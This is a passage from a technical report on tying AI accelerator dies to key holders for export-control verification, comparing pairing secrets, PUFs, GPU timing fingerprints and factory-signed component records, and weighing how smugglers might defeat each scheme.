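Pay television has tested pairing on a large scale against hostile owners. The smartcard corresponds to the key holder, and the main chip in the set-top box to the compute die. The broadcaster scrambles each channel with a key called a control word, which changes every few seconds. The card checks the subscription, recovers the control word and passes it to the box, which unscrambles the picture.

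In older systems, the card sent the control word to the box unencrypted. Rambus' *Robust security against control word sharing* (2015) dates the resulting piracy to about 1990. Pirates captured control words from a card with a valid subscription and sent them to other people's boxes, at first by modem and later over the internet. The consultancy Farncombe warned that the spread of permanent broadband was making the problem worse. People also moved the card itself. In Scientific American's *June 12 digital TV deadline approaches*, Dennis Flaharty, head of a pay-television security supplier, described removing the card from its box as a popular approach.

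Operators responded by putting a pairing key in the box's main chip. The card encrypts each control word so that only that chip can use it. Recording the traffic between the card and the box yields nothing useful, and neither does putting the card into a different box.

The card in this arrangement encrypts its answer instead of requiring proof from the chip first. In attestation, the key holder could likewise encrypt σ with *S*, and the die would decrypt it and pass it on. The verifier could receive a valid signature only if the die had taken part. This saves a message, but the key holder would be signing measurements without evidence that they came from the die. The MAC exchange is therefore better when the verifier needs to check the accelerator's firmware as well as its identity.

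Pirates then attacked the chips. Rambus says they extracted control words and pairing keys from set-top boxes. (Rambus was selling a hardware security block to prevent this, so it had an interest in stressing the danger.) Security Explorations' *Digital satellite TV platform* reports that the company's researchers found ways to recover control words from two STMicroelectronics chips, the STi7100 and STi7111. On the STi7111 they also recovered the pairing key, which ended the exclusive relationship between card and box. Boxes with these flaws were still in use seven years after the disclosure.

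It is hard to tell from this how much piracy the pairing prevented, but the move to attacking chips suggests that the easier methods had stopped working on paired boxes. Pairing may work better for accelerators. Every subscriber to a television channel needs the same control word, so one compromised box can serve thousands of viewers. But if each accelerator has a different secret, a smuggler who extracts one secret can hide the absence of only that accelerator.

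### How a pairing can fail

The damage from compromised firmware depends on whether the firmware can read *S* or only use it. Attackers who can read the secret can copy it into a decoy. If a hardware block computes the tags and never releases *S*, attackers can mount only the distant-die attack.

Some chips restrict secrets to the earliest stages of start-up. STMicroelectronics' *Security features on STM32H5 MCUs* describes start-up code that passes through three levels and locks each one as it leaves. Later firmware cannot return to a lower level without a reset. If the die keeps *S* at the first level, a bug in the main firmware does not expose it. A bug in the start-up code could still expose it, and on many chips the first part of that code is permanent, so the manufacturer cannot fix it after sale.

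The die has to answer challenges long after start-up, when a secret from the first level is no longer available. The start-up code can load *S* into a hardware block that later firmware can use but not read. Giving the main firmware a copy of *S* instead would undo the protection.

A key holder that checks the die only at start-up is weaker still. It cannot detect that a decoy has replaced the die at the other end of its wires, so it may keep signing for the decoy until it loses power. Requiring a MAC on every signing command prevents this. Short sessions also help by limiting how long a stolen session key is useful. NXP's chip can end a session after a fixed number of commands, but the user can extend the session, so the limit does little against a hostile user.

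Manufacturers can also defeat their own pairing by using one secret for a whole product line. NXP supplies every SE050 of a given type with the same channel keys, and its guidelines require customers to replace them at first use. The shared keys are easy to find. When a developer whose secure channel would not open asked on NXP's forum whether the chip could work without one, NXP's staff pointed to a software file with options for selecting the predefined keys (daisuke2, *SE050C2HQ1 middle ware integration issue*).

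Replacing the default keys does not guarantee that each pair gets its own key. NXP's guidelines require a different public-private key pair in each chip, but for shared secrets they only recommend different values where the application allows it. If a manufacturer loaded the same new secret into 100,000 accelerators, any of them could again stand in for any other, and one leak would break all the pairings.

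Even with a different secret in every pair and no firmware bugs, a well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract *S* physically from a compute die, which usually has less protection against this than a secure element. Whether a smuggler would try this depends on the price per accelerator and on whether the die still works afterwards. A television pirate could sacrifice a set-top box, but a method that destroys the chip is useless to someone who wants to sell it.

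### Linux's protected sessions with the TPM

Linux developers tried to secure the connection to a TPM, a separate security chip, without a factory pairing, and the results show what such a pairing contributes. A TPM usually communicates with the processor over a slow bus on the board. An attacker can put a small device called an interposer on the bus to read or change the traffic. The abstract of an OSFC conference talk, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, puts the cost of the equipment below $30 and proposes a channel based on a DICE identity in the processor.

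The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* explains that a protected channel has to start from a secret that the attacker does not know. A paired processor and TPM would have one already. Since ordinary computers do not, the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the following procedure:

1. At start-up, the TPM derives a key pair from its "null seed", a random value that changes at every reset, and sends the kernel the public key.
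2. For each operation, the kernel uses the public key to send a random value that only the TPM can recover. Both sides derive a temporary key from this value and use it to authenticate the command and the reply.
3. Once the system is running, other software can check through the TPM manufacturer's certificate that the key from step 1 belongs to a genuine TPM.

An attacker might reset the TPM halfway through and feed it false measurements, but the reset changes the seed, so the kernel's sessions stop working. The scheme is weak between steps 1 and 3, when an interposer can substitute its own public key. According to the kernel documentation, the later check should expose the substitution, but any secrets used during start-up may have leaked by then.

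Chris Fenner, a Google engineer, doubted that the feature achieved its purpose. He argued on the kernel mailing list that an attacker who can intercept some commands can intercept all of them, including the one that creates the key (Fenner, 2025). His objection applies to the kernel's sessions by themselves. The check in step 3 is meant to answer it, but it helps only on machines where someone has set it up.

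In May 2024 Jarkko Sakkinen (2024), who maintains the kernel's TPM code, proposed making the protection optional because it slowed start-up. Larabel reports in *Linux To Allow Disabling TPM PCR Integrity Protection Due To Performance Bottleneck* that Linux 6.12 then added a setting to turn off part of it. In August 2025 Fenner published measurements from a common Infineon TPM, which Sakkinen quoted in a reply. Adding one measurement to the TPM's record took 4 to 5 milliseconds without the protection and about 139 with it. Loading the key took 30 of those 139 milliseconds, and opening the session and recording the measurement took 108. At that rate, 1,000 measurements take more than two minutes instead of about five seconds, which fits users' reports of start-up times tripling.

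Later that month, Sakkinen posted a patch to turn the feature off by default. Another reviewer, Jonathan McDowell, agreed that it slowed the system without adding enough benefit. The change went into the pull request for Linux 6.18 in October. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected to the explanation that the feature was merely slow, because it also stopped some TPMs from working. Sakkinen accepted the point and promised a plan for repairs. In December 2025, Sakkinen posted the eighth version of a set of patches to streamline the sessions.

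Even a fast and reliable version would not bind a TPM to its computer. The sessions let the kernel check the TPM's replies, but the TPM does not verify which computer it is serving. A TPM moved to another machine would open the same kind of session there. A factory secret could fix this if the TPM required it for signing, and it would probably also be faster. Opening one of Linux's sessions requires public-key arithmetic, which is slow on a TPM, whereas a MAC needs only a hash function or a simple cipher.

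### What a shared secret would cost

The die needs very little extra hardware. NXP's three channel keys are 384 bits in total. If a designer stores each bit twice in case a fuse fails, the die needs 768 fuses, which take up a negligible area on a large processor. Deriving *S* from a secret the die already has would need no extra fuses.

Writing the fuses is also quick. At an assumed 100 microseconds each, 768 fuses take about 77 milliseconds. Generating the secret, writing it to both chips, locking it and testing the result might take five seconds in all. A manufacturer pairing one million accelerators a year would need about 1,400 hours on one production station, or six days on ten stations running around the clock.

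Key-handling equipment costs more, and how much is needed depends on how far the manufacturer trusts its assembly plant. If the chips generate *S* themselves, as in Microchip's procedure, the plant needs little equipment but has to keep anyone from recording the exchange. STMicroelectronics' fuse-writing procedure uses a hardware security module and counts the chips it programs, so a contractor cannot secretly make extra ones. NXP will install customer-specific keys for orders above 150,000 chips, and its distributors do so for smaller orders. If the modules, secure rooms and staff cost $2 million a year, which is only an assumption, they would add $2 to the cost of each accelerator at a volume of one million a year.

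The delay per signature is a few milliseconds. Suppose the two nonces and the tag are 32 bytes each and the measurement is a 48-byte hash, making 144 bytes. I2C, the two-wire bus that many secure elements use, needs nine clock cycles per byte. At 400,000 cycles a second, the transfer takes:

144 × 9 / 400,000 = 0.0032 seconds

The MAC calculations and bus addressing add a little more. Linux had problems because it repeated a much slower procedure for every measurement during start-up. An accelerator that attests once a day could tolerate either delay.

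The larger expense is probably designing and testing the compute die. It needs protected storage for *S*, a hardware block that can use the secret without revealing it, and firmware that responds to the key holder while the accelerator is working. A manufacturer can include all this in a new generation, but it can change only the firmware on accelerators already in data centres. Pairing those accelerators would rely on whatever protected storage the die already has, and someone would have to do it on machines already in their owners' possession.

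## Fingerprints measured from the die itself

A shared secret identifies a die only while no other chip has a copy. But each die also has physical features that the manufacturer cannot control or reproduce in another chip. Even in chips from the same production line, transistors switch at slightly different voltages, and signals take slightly different times to cross the same wire.

A binding can use this variation in two ways. A circuit inside the die can turn it into a secret key, which must be identical every time. Alternatively, a test program can measure the variation, and the verifier can compare the result with an earlier measurement of the same die. These two measurements only need to be similar.

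### Regenerating a key inside the die

The circuit that produces such a key is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to 2002, when Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through tokens containing randomly placed particles and used the speckle pattern as an identifier. Gassend and colleagues built a version in silicon the same year.

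The most convenient kind of fingerprint for a large processor uses SRAM, the fast memory already on the die. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two matching halves. *Implementation of password manager with sram-based physical unclonable function* (2020) describes how a tiny mismatch between the halves makes some cells tend to start at 0 and others at 1 when the power comes on. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) reports an experiment on an old NVIDIA graphics card, the GTX 295. After power-up, a program read nearly all of the 491,520 bytes of shared memory in each GPU. Many bits kept the same value over 17 restarts, while others varied. Another GTX 295 had a different pattern.

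The varying bits are a problem for a key, because one wrong bit produces a useless key. Even a normally stable cell can flip with changes in temperature or supply voltage, or as the silicon ages, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026). Designers therefore add an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to repair a limited number of wrong bits. At the factory, the die does the following:

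1. It reads its start-up pattern *w*.
2. It chooses a random key *k* and encodes it as a longer string, c = Encode(k).
3. It stores the helper data h = w ⊕ c and erases everything else. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.

At each later start, the die reads a slightly different pattern, w′ = w ⊕ e, where *e* marks the flipped bits. It then computes:

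h ⊕ w′ = c ⊕ e

The result is the original codeword with a few errors, which the decoder removes to recover *k*.

The simplest code repeats each key bit 15 times and takes a majority vote. If each cell has a 5% chance of flipping, a vote is wrong only when at least 8 of the 15 flip, which happens about once in 5.5 million votes. A 256-bit key would need 3,840 cells, more than better codes need, and would fail at about one startup in 21,000.

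The helper data can be stored in ordinary flash memory beside the die, because it reveals nothing about *k* if each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. If 60% of the cells start as 1, the helper data leaks information about the key, because a 15-bit block contains about nine 1s when the key bit is 0 but about six when it is 1. Designers allow for this by starting with more bits than they need and hashing them down to a shorter key. They also have to stop attackers from learning about the key by altering the helper data and observing which changes make key recovery fail.

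The regenerated key can serve as the permanent secret *F* from which the die calculates its shared secret *S*, and the rest of the binding works as before. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) argues that PUFs resist physical extraction better than stored keys because the secret exists only during operation. A laboratory would have to capture the key while the chip is running, rather than read it from fuses in an unpowered die. But malicious firmware that can read the key during operation can copy it as easily as a stored key.

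### Letting the verifier compare fingerprints

A measured fingerprint needs no key in the die. Before the sale, the manufacturer runs a test on the die with many different seeds, random numbers that set the details of the test, and sends the results to whoever keeps the register of pairings. A later check runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the key holder a nonce *n* and a seed *s* that it has never used with this die.
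2. The die runs the test with *s* and produces a fingerprint *f*.
3. The key holder signs *n*, *s* and a hash of *f*.
4. The verifier checks the signature and measures how far *f* is from the registered fingerprint for *s*.
5. If the distance is below a set limit, the verifier accepts.

Without a fresh seed, the owner could record one correct fingerprint, ship the die abroad and keep sending the recording.

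With a shared secret, the key holder has to reject a wrong tag itself because the verifier never sees the die's tag. Here the verifier sees the fingerprint and can judge it much better than the key holder could. A secure element typically stores some tens of kilobytes, whereas the reference fingerprints for one die could need gigabytes. Storing them in the key holder would also put them in the owner's building, where anyone who broke into the chip would obtain the answers to all future checks. Finally, a match is a matter of degree, so assessing it takes judgement. The verifier can compare a doubtful result with those of other GPUs, notice a die drifting over several months, or ask for another run.

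The key holder's signature ties the fingerprint to the nonce and to anything else in the same report. The signature does not show where the fingerprint came from, so stopping the distant-die attack still requires a separate proximity check.

### From tracking browsers to identifying H200s

Much of the evidence that identical GPUs are distinguishable comes from research on web privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could recognise a computer from small speed differences between its GPU's execution units, which calculate in parallel. The page has the GPU draw a set of points, gives selected units a slow calculation, and times the whole drawing. It repeats this with different units, and the resulting list of times is the fingerprint.

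In the same study, the researchers ran an experiment close to a transplant on two identical PCs whose GPUs were part of the main processor. When they swapped the hard drives, the classifier still labelled each machine by its processor. When they returned the drives and swapped the processors, the labels moved with the processors. The fingerprint therefore came from the silicon rather than the rest of the computer, as a binding requires.

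Later methods replaced timing with races between threads, the many small tasks a GPU runs at once. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, had threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and recorded the order in which they got it. On six identical PCs, this was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and 1.2 to 1.5 times as accurate, depending on the browser. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, had threads increment a shared counter. Their classifier identified devices from a set of 500 with 70% accuracy.

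In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) adapted the counter race to track AI chips. They wanted an alternative to keys stored on the GPU, because an owner with laboratory equipment might extract such keys and put them on a decoy.

The test relies on the GPU's division into streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which runs its own threads. The H200, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU used in the experiment, has 132 SMs. After a warm-up, the test runs many rounds. In each round, one thread on each SM waits briefly and then adds one to a shared counter. The seed determines which thread this is and how long it waits. The additions are "atomic", meaning the hardware completes one before starting the next, and each thread records the counter's value from just before its own addition. These values give the order in which the SMs reached the counter, and together they form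 the fingerprint.

Tee and Happel refined the test by trial and error because the internal workings of NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. They have good evidence that the pattern differs between GPUs but cannot explain in detail why.

They rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the test 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. They measured the distance between two fingerprints *f* and *g* by adding up the differences between corresponding values:

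d(f, g) = Σ |f_i − g_i|

For each GPU and seed, Tee and Happel treated eight runs as registered fingerprints and the other two as later checks, then averaged over the possible ways of dividing the runs. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). The errors occurred because a GPU occasionally produces a run unlike its others. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%). In another test, with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints on the same GPU.

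| Experiment | Devices to choose from | Correct identifications | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laor and colleagues, PCs with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs | 10 | 95.8% | 10% |
| Laor and colleagues, PCs with Intel HD 4600 graphics | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 | 70% | 0.2% |
| Tee and Happel, one run | 24 | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Tee and Happel, better of two runs | 24 | 100% | 4.2% |

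The confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be for 480 and 240 independent trials. But the runs came from only 24 GPUs, and repeated runs on one GPU are not independent evidence about GPUs in general, so the uncertainty about a new batch of H200s is larger than the intervals indicate.

### One GPU among 24 and one among 100,000

Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs, while 100,000 GPUs form about 5 billion. If none of the 276 pairs is similar enough to confuse, a common rule of thumb (3/*N* for zero events in *N* trials) puts the upper limit on the true rate of confusable pairs at about 1.1%. Even this limit is optimistic, because the pairs share GPUs. At that rate, each GPU in the fleet of 100,000 would have about 1,100 look-alikes. The real number may be zero, but testing 24 GPUs cannot establish that.

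DrawnApart's accuracy fell sharply when the group grew. Among roughly 2,000 volunteers' computers, it identified the right one 5.4% of the time after collecting one set of measurements from each, and 9.2% of the time after ten sets. Some of the decline came from differences in software and workload, which the researchers could control in the laboratory but not on volunteers' computers.

The key holder's certificate identifies the accelerator that should be there, so a verifier tracking exports only has to confirm or reject that claim, rather than pick one GPU out of 100,000. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024), which is about recognising processors through a web browser, calls this the easier problem because there are only two possible answers.

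Suppose that a randomly chosen wrong GPU has a probability *q* of passing as the right one. When a verifier searches a fleet of *N* GPUs for the right one, the probability that at least one wrong GPU also matches is:

1 − (1 − q)^(N − 1)

With q = 1 in 10,000, this is 0.2% for 24 GPUs but more than 99.99% for 100,000. When the verifier confirms a single claim, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000 however large the fleet is.

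The probability is higher if the smuggler can choose the decoy. At the same value of *q*, each GPU in a fleet of 100,000 has about ten look-alikes. A large operator could search for them and keep one GPU to answer for several others. The verifier could counter this by testing all the look-alikes at once, since one GPU cannot run ten full tests simultaneously.

Confirmation also requires a limit on the acceptable distance, which Tee and Happel's accuracy figures do not cover. Their method always chooses the nearest registered GPU, even when the GPU being tested is not in the register. Operators of a real system would need to measure how often a limit accepts a wrong GPU and how often it rejects the right one. If it wrongly rejected 0.1% of honest results, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms a day. Allowing a second run would reduce these but would also give a decoy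 a second chance to pass.

### Why a slow test is a poor measure of distance

Tee and Happel propose using the same reply to establish both the GPU's identity and its location. If a verifier knows how long the test takes, it can subtract that from the total response time and attribute the rest to signal travel. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light.

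The difficulty is that any uncertainty in the duration of the test becomes uncertainty about distance. If a run of 2.9 seconds varies by 1%, that is 29 milliseconds. In this time a signal can make a round trip to a place at the far end of:

0.029 × 200,000 / 2 = 2,900 km of fibre

Shenzhen, in southern China, is only about 2,600 km from Singapore in a straight line. If the cable route were direct enough, an accelerator registered in Singapore could be in Shenzhen and its reply would arrive no later than a slightly slow reply from Singapore.

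The paper gives no figure for how much the running time varies, but 1% would not be surprising. A chip changes its clock speed with its workload and temperature, as Swift explains for ordinary processors. The owner could also overclock the GPU or find a faster way to run the test, then use the time saved to hide that the signal travelled farther. The verifier would have to know the running time to within about one part in 9,000 to locate a GPU within about 20 miles, which is the best accuracy CSET considers achievable.

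A shorter test would help. Laor and colleagues built a prototype that identified their ten oldest PCs with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds. A 1% variation in that time corresponds to 150 km of fibre, which is still too large an error for checking an address. It makes more sense to use the fingerprint only for identity and to measure distance with a much faster exchange.

### Topology certificates

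In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) consider a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether the provider has replaced it. Their program measures how many clock cycles each SM needs to read from different regions of memory. The resulting table of delays reflects the layout of connections on the chip. The program hashes a summary of this table, together with information about the software, settings and network location, into a small certificate that the verifier can check without a GPU.

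Alpay and Alpay kept an NVIDIA RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and took a snapshot of its delays about once a minute. The delays for a typical SM varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every snapshot correlated above 0.999 with the first. This suggests that a verifier could fingerprint a GPU without waiting for it to be idle.

The evidence that the certificates identify individual GPUs is much weaker. The reported 100% accuracy comes from distinguishing an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 SMs. Alpay and Alpay removed differences in average speed before classifying, but testing two different models cannot show whether the method separates two GPUs of the same model. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier fingerprinting studies for the claim that individual GPUs can be distinguished.

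The method is more convincing as a test of which GPU model is present. The older V100 showed a single memory domain, the H200 showed two halves of 66 SMs each, and the B200 showed two dies of 74 SMs each, with reads from one die to the other taking an extra 30 cycles. A smuggler who left a cheaper model as a decoy would have to make it imitate the memory structure of the original.

The certificate also lacks the challenge needed for tracking exports. The correct table of delays is the same each time, so an owner who has measured it once could have a decoy report it again. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a GPU elsewhere from using a nearby computer as a relay, but their network measurements timed connections to the host computer, while the fingerprint came from a separate program. Hashing the two results together shows that nobody has changed them since, but not that the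 GPU was next to the computer that answered.

### Predicting answers and running out of questions

A seeded fingerprint is useful only if the owner cannot predict the result for a new seed. Researchers have met this problem with PUFs that answer challenges instead of regenerating a key. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, and the challenge determines their route through each stage. The output bit shows which signal won. Because the delays simply add up, the result depends on the sign of a sum:

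Δ = w_0 + w_1 φ_1(c) + … + w_64 φ_64(c)

Here the values φ_i(c) follow from the challenge *c*, and the 65 weights describe one particular chip with 64 stages. A standard machine-learning program can estimate the weights from a few thousand challenges and answers, then predict most other answers. A decoy with the 65 weights can therefore imitate the circuit without physically copying it. Designers have made the sum harder to learn by combining several such circuits, and attackers have responded with better models. A PUF used only to regenerate a key avoids this attack because its raw output never leaves the chip.

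The owner of an accelerator could collect plenty of data for a similar model of the counter race. At 2.9 seconds a run, one GPU can produce almost 30,000 fingerprints a day for seeds the owner chooses. The seed determines the waiting times, and the remaining differences may depend largely on how quickly each SM reaches the counter. If a few hundred numbers describe those differences, a computer could calculate an acceptable fingerprint after the GPU has been removed. The fingerprint would not have to be exact, because the verifier must accept normal variation between runs. Tee and Happel recognise that the scheme is secure only if no such simulation can finish within the allowed time, and they call for repeated attempts to break it.

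They also suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a smuggler cannot prepare for all of them. This would make modelling harder, but the manufacturer would have to run the secret programs on every GPU before selling it, because a program invented later would have no registered results for comparison.

The stock of seeds has the same limitation. Once the verifier uses a seed, the owner knows the answer, so the seed can't be reused. When the stock runs out, a trusted party has to run new tests on a GPU that the owner already has. The verifier could avoid this by building a model of each GPU and predicting the answers to new seeds. But if the verifier can do that from registered fingerprints, the owner can probably do it too.

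### Ageing, temperature and software updates

An accelerator registered at the factory will be switched off, shipped and installed before its fingerprint is first checked in use. Laor and colleagues found that restarting a machine can be enough to change its fingerprint. They had identified ten PCs with 93% accuracy, but a classifier trained before a restart was right only 50.3% of the time afterwards. Some machines kept the same fingerprint, while others changed considerably at every restart.

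A software update also reduced accuracy on the same hardware, from about 90% across six versions of Chrome 80 to about 60% with Chrome 81. Training on several versions restored it to about 90%. A new driver could have the same effect on data-centre GPUs by changing how they distribute work. The verifier could require a fixed version of the test software, or the manufacturer could put the test in signed firmware and measure how each update changes the results on a sample of GPUs.

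Less is known about the effects of heat and age. DrawnApart worked equally well between 26 and 37 °C, but data-centre GPUs run much hotter, and the RTX 5090 in Alpay and Alpay's test had a median temperature of 62 °C. Laor and colleagues also followed 21 PCs for 24 days and saw accuracy decline slightly in Chrome, but an accelerator may run under heavy load for five years, and its transistors slow down by different amounts over that time. Encouragingly, Hohentanner and colleagues report stable accuracy under various device conditions across more than 2 million fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet tested their version across temperatures, restarts or transport.

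PUF designers can deal with drift by adding more error correction. A verifier of fingerprints can widen the acceptable distance, but this makes decoys more likely to pass. Updating the references is awkward because each seed is used only once. The result from today's seed shows how the GPU has changed, but the verifier has to infer from it how the references for thousands of unused seeds should change.

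### Showing that the compute units work

Unlike a stored key, a measured fingerprint can expose a dead die, because the counter race runs on the SMs themselves. If some SMs have failed, their values will be missing or wrong. The topology program likewise treats a missing SM as a failed measurement.

But counting and waiting exercise only a small part of an SM, so a GPU with faulty matrix-multiplication units could pass. The manufacturer could add matrix multiplications to the test, which would make it check capacity better but probably take longer.

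### What fingerprinting would cost

The largest burden in adding a new GPU is the time it takes to register enough seeds. The table assumes five years of checks, each with a new seed, and eight registered runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, as in Tee and Happel's experiment. It also assumes 1,000 rounds per run and four bytes per recorded value, which makes a fingerprint about 0.5 megabytes on a GPU with 132 SMs.

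| Frequency of checks | Seeds per GPU | Registration time per GPU | Storage per GPU | Storage for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 23 minutes | 0.25 GB | 25 TB |
| Weekly | 261 | 1.7 hours | 1.1 GB | 110 TB |
| Daily | 1,826 | 11.8 hours | 7.7 GB | 770 TB |

If an hour of GPU time is worth $3, registration costs about $1 per GPU for monthly checks, $5 for weekly checks and $35 for daily ones. A factory with 1,000 test positions could register 100,000 GPUs for weekly checks in about seven days. Storage is a minor expense, since six 20-terabyte hard drives would hold one copy of the weekly records. Secret reserve programs would increase all these figures, as would re-registering a GPU after a repair.

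Each check with two runs would occupy the GPU for about six seconds, or 0.007% of a day if the checks were daily. The interruption could waste more time than the test takes, because large training jobs keep thousands of GPUs in step and a pause on one delays the rest. If the operator had to save, stop and restart the job, losing five minutes each day, the loss would rise to 0.35% of the GPU's time. Checking between jobs would avoid most of this loss if the verifier allowed some flexibility about when the test ran.

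A PUF has almost none of this overhead. It takes a fraction of a second at start-up, needs only a few kilobytes of helper data and never runs out of challenges. But the manufacturer has to design it into the die or reserve some existing SRAM for it, whereas a fingerprinting program can run on GPUs already on the market. Someone would still have to register those GPUs while they were known to be genuine and in the right place.

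## Pairings recorded when the board is assembled

A fingerprint or a shared secret can identify one die, but the verifier also has to know which key holder that die belongs with. This is easiest to establish during assembly, when the factory has both parts. The manufacturer can then sign a record linking the die's identity, the key holder's public key and the board's serial number. This record is an example of Parno's trusted statement about which TPM a machine contains, with the factory as the trusted party.

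### The record and how a verifier uses it

A minimal record needs these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Die identity | A hash of a public key on the die, or a reference to its registered fingerprints | Specifies which die must take part |
| Key holder's public key | *pk* | Specifies whose signatures count |
| Board serial number | The number printed on the board | Lets an inspector match the record to an object |
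| Assembly details | Site and date | Lets the manufacturer withdraw a bad batch |
| Record number | Its own number and that of any record it replaces | Prevents use of an outdated record |

With *id* for the die identity, *b* for the board serial number and *t* for the remaining fields, the manufacturer computes a signature using its own private key, *sk_M*:

ρ = Sign(sk_M, id ‖ pk ‖ b ‖ t)

Suppose a verifier wants to check board number 4471:

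1. The verifier looks up the record for board 4471 and checks ρ using the manufacturer's certificate chain.
2. The verifier confirms that the manufacturer has not withdrawn or replaced the record.
3. The verifier sends a nonce *n* to the key holder and checks the reply against *pk*.
4. The verifier obtains the identity of the die now attached to the key holder.
5. If that identity equals *id*, the verifier accepts the pair.

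The hard part is obtaining the die's identity. If the die has to sign *n* with its own key, a decoy without that key fails. But if software on the server reads a serial number and passes it on, a decoy only has to repeat the number, which may well be printed on the board.

The record lists which die goes with which key holder, but the factory signed it long before *n* existed. The verifier can therefore use the record to detect a mismatch only with live, authenticated readings of both identities. Without those readings, the record cannot stop a transplant.

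The other designs still need a record. A verifier can check a fingerprint only by comparing it with a registered one. Valid signatures from two chips do not show that the chips belong together, and without a record, a proximity check shows only that some die is near the key holder. A shared secret builds the pairing into the hardware, but someone still has to record which public key belongs to which exported accelerator.

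### Platform certificates

The closest existing format is the platform certificate. Version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines it as a statement that a specific computer contains a specific TPM and trusted start-up components. The certificate must give the computer's manufacturer, model and version, and refer to the TPM's endorsement key certificate, in which the TPM's maker vouches for a key inside the chip. The computer's serial number is optional, although companies need it if they want to match their inventory to their TPMs. The computer's manufacturer usually issues the certificate, and should sign it only if satisfied that the machine contains that TPM.

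An accelerator would appear in an optional list of components, which the standard classifies as unrelated to security. Each entry must give the component's class, manufacturer and model, but the serial number is optional. A certificate can therefore comply with the standard while identifying an accelerator only by its model, so any other accelerator of that model would match the certificate.

The issuer can do better by linking an entry to the component's own platform certificate. The verifier can then follow a tree of certificates from the server down to its boards. If the accelerator board's certificate refers to a key on the die, the verifier can challenge the die to prove that it holds that key.

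Platform certificates normally remain valid for the life of the machine, so the standard includes ways to handle changes. The manufacturer can revoke a certificate if, for example, someone replaces the TPM. For most other changes, a reseller or system integrator can issue a delta certificate, which lists only what the issuer added, modified or removed and refers to the certificate it amends. If a reseller adds memory and an integrator later adds a network card, their two delta certificates form a chain attached to the original. A delta certificate must keep the original expiry date and cannot cover a replacement TPM.

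These rules treat the TPM as the fixed part of the machine and everything else as replaceable. That is awkward for tracking accelerators, because the die being tracked is one of the replaceable parts. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) states that the organisation that owns the machine generally issues the delta certificate. A smuggler who could issue these certificates could certify a decoy, so an export authority should accept them only from the manufacturer or an approved repairer.

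The current version, 2.1, dates from January 2026. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a certificate can now cover several roots of trust, including TPMs and DICE identities. In principle, one certificate could therefore provide the record that binding requires by identifying both a separate key holder and a die with its own DICE key. Anyone may issue a platform certificate, and the verifier's policy determines which issuers to trust.

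### Dell's and Intel's factory records

Dell's Secured Component Verification creates a signed inventory of each server. After assembly, a program on the server collects identifying details of the components. Dell's certificate authority then signs a certificate containing this inventory and a public key. The iDRAC, Dell's version of a BMC, holds the matching private key and stores the certificate. Dell also keeps a central copy of the certificate. The factory repeats the check before shipping.

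The buyer starts the server from a trusted copy of an operating system and runs Dell's checking tool. The tool verifies the certificate and challenges the iDRAC to prove that it has the private key. It compares the current components with the signed inventory only after these checks.

Dell hired the security firm NCC Group to review the scheme. The resulting report, *Secured Component Verification* (2021), notes that the inventory has no challenge-response protocol of its own. The tool authenticates the iDRAC and then relies on it to report the other hardware. The TPM could also attest remotely, but at the time the iDRAC was the only component whose identity certificate was in the inventory. Most component makers did not yet offer strong attestation.

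NCC Group assessed the scheme against someone who intercepts a server during delivery, tampers with it and sends it on. The buyer then wants an accurate result and will supply a clean operating system for the check. An owner who wants to hide a missing accelerator also controls the operating system used for the check, but has reason to falsify the result.

Intel's Transparent Supply Chain covers computers from many manufacturers. According to Intel (2026), the factory collects the component data and sends it to Intel, which signs it at its high-security facility. Intel has a separate signing authority for each supplier. The most detailed file that Intel (2025) describes is a spreadsheet that lists every component, including its serial number, batch, seller and position in the machine. A second file is a snapshot of the main components, taken at the final test station.

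Intel's checking tool compares the snapshot with the parts in the delivered computer. The check fails if a part is changed or missing, but an added part causes only a warning. A settings file controls which types of component the tool checks. It has no entry for add-in accelerators, and the checks on network cards and integrated graphics are off by default. These choices may suit an IT department that wants few false alarms, but when the tool is used to detect smuggling, the suspect should not control the settings.

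The tool matches the TPM to the platform certificate by comparing the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key certificate. As Intel describes it, this comparison does not require the TPM to use its private key. A certificate is public and easy to copy, so reading its serial number does not prove that the chip with the matching key is present.

### What the NIST demonstration tested

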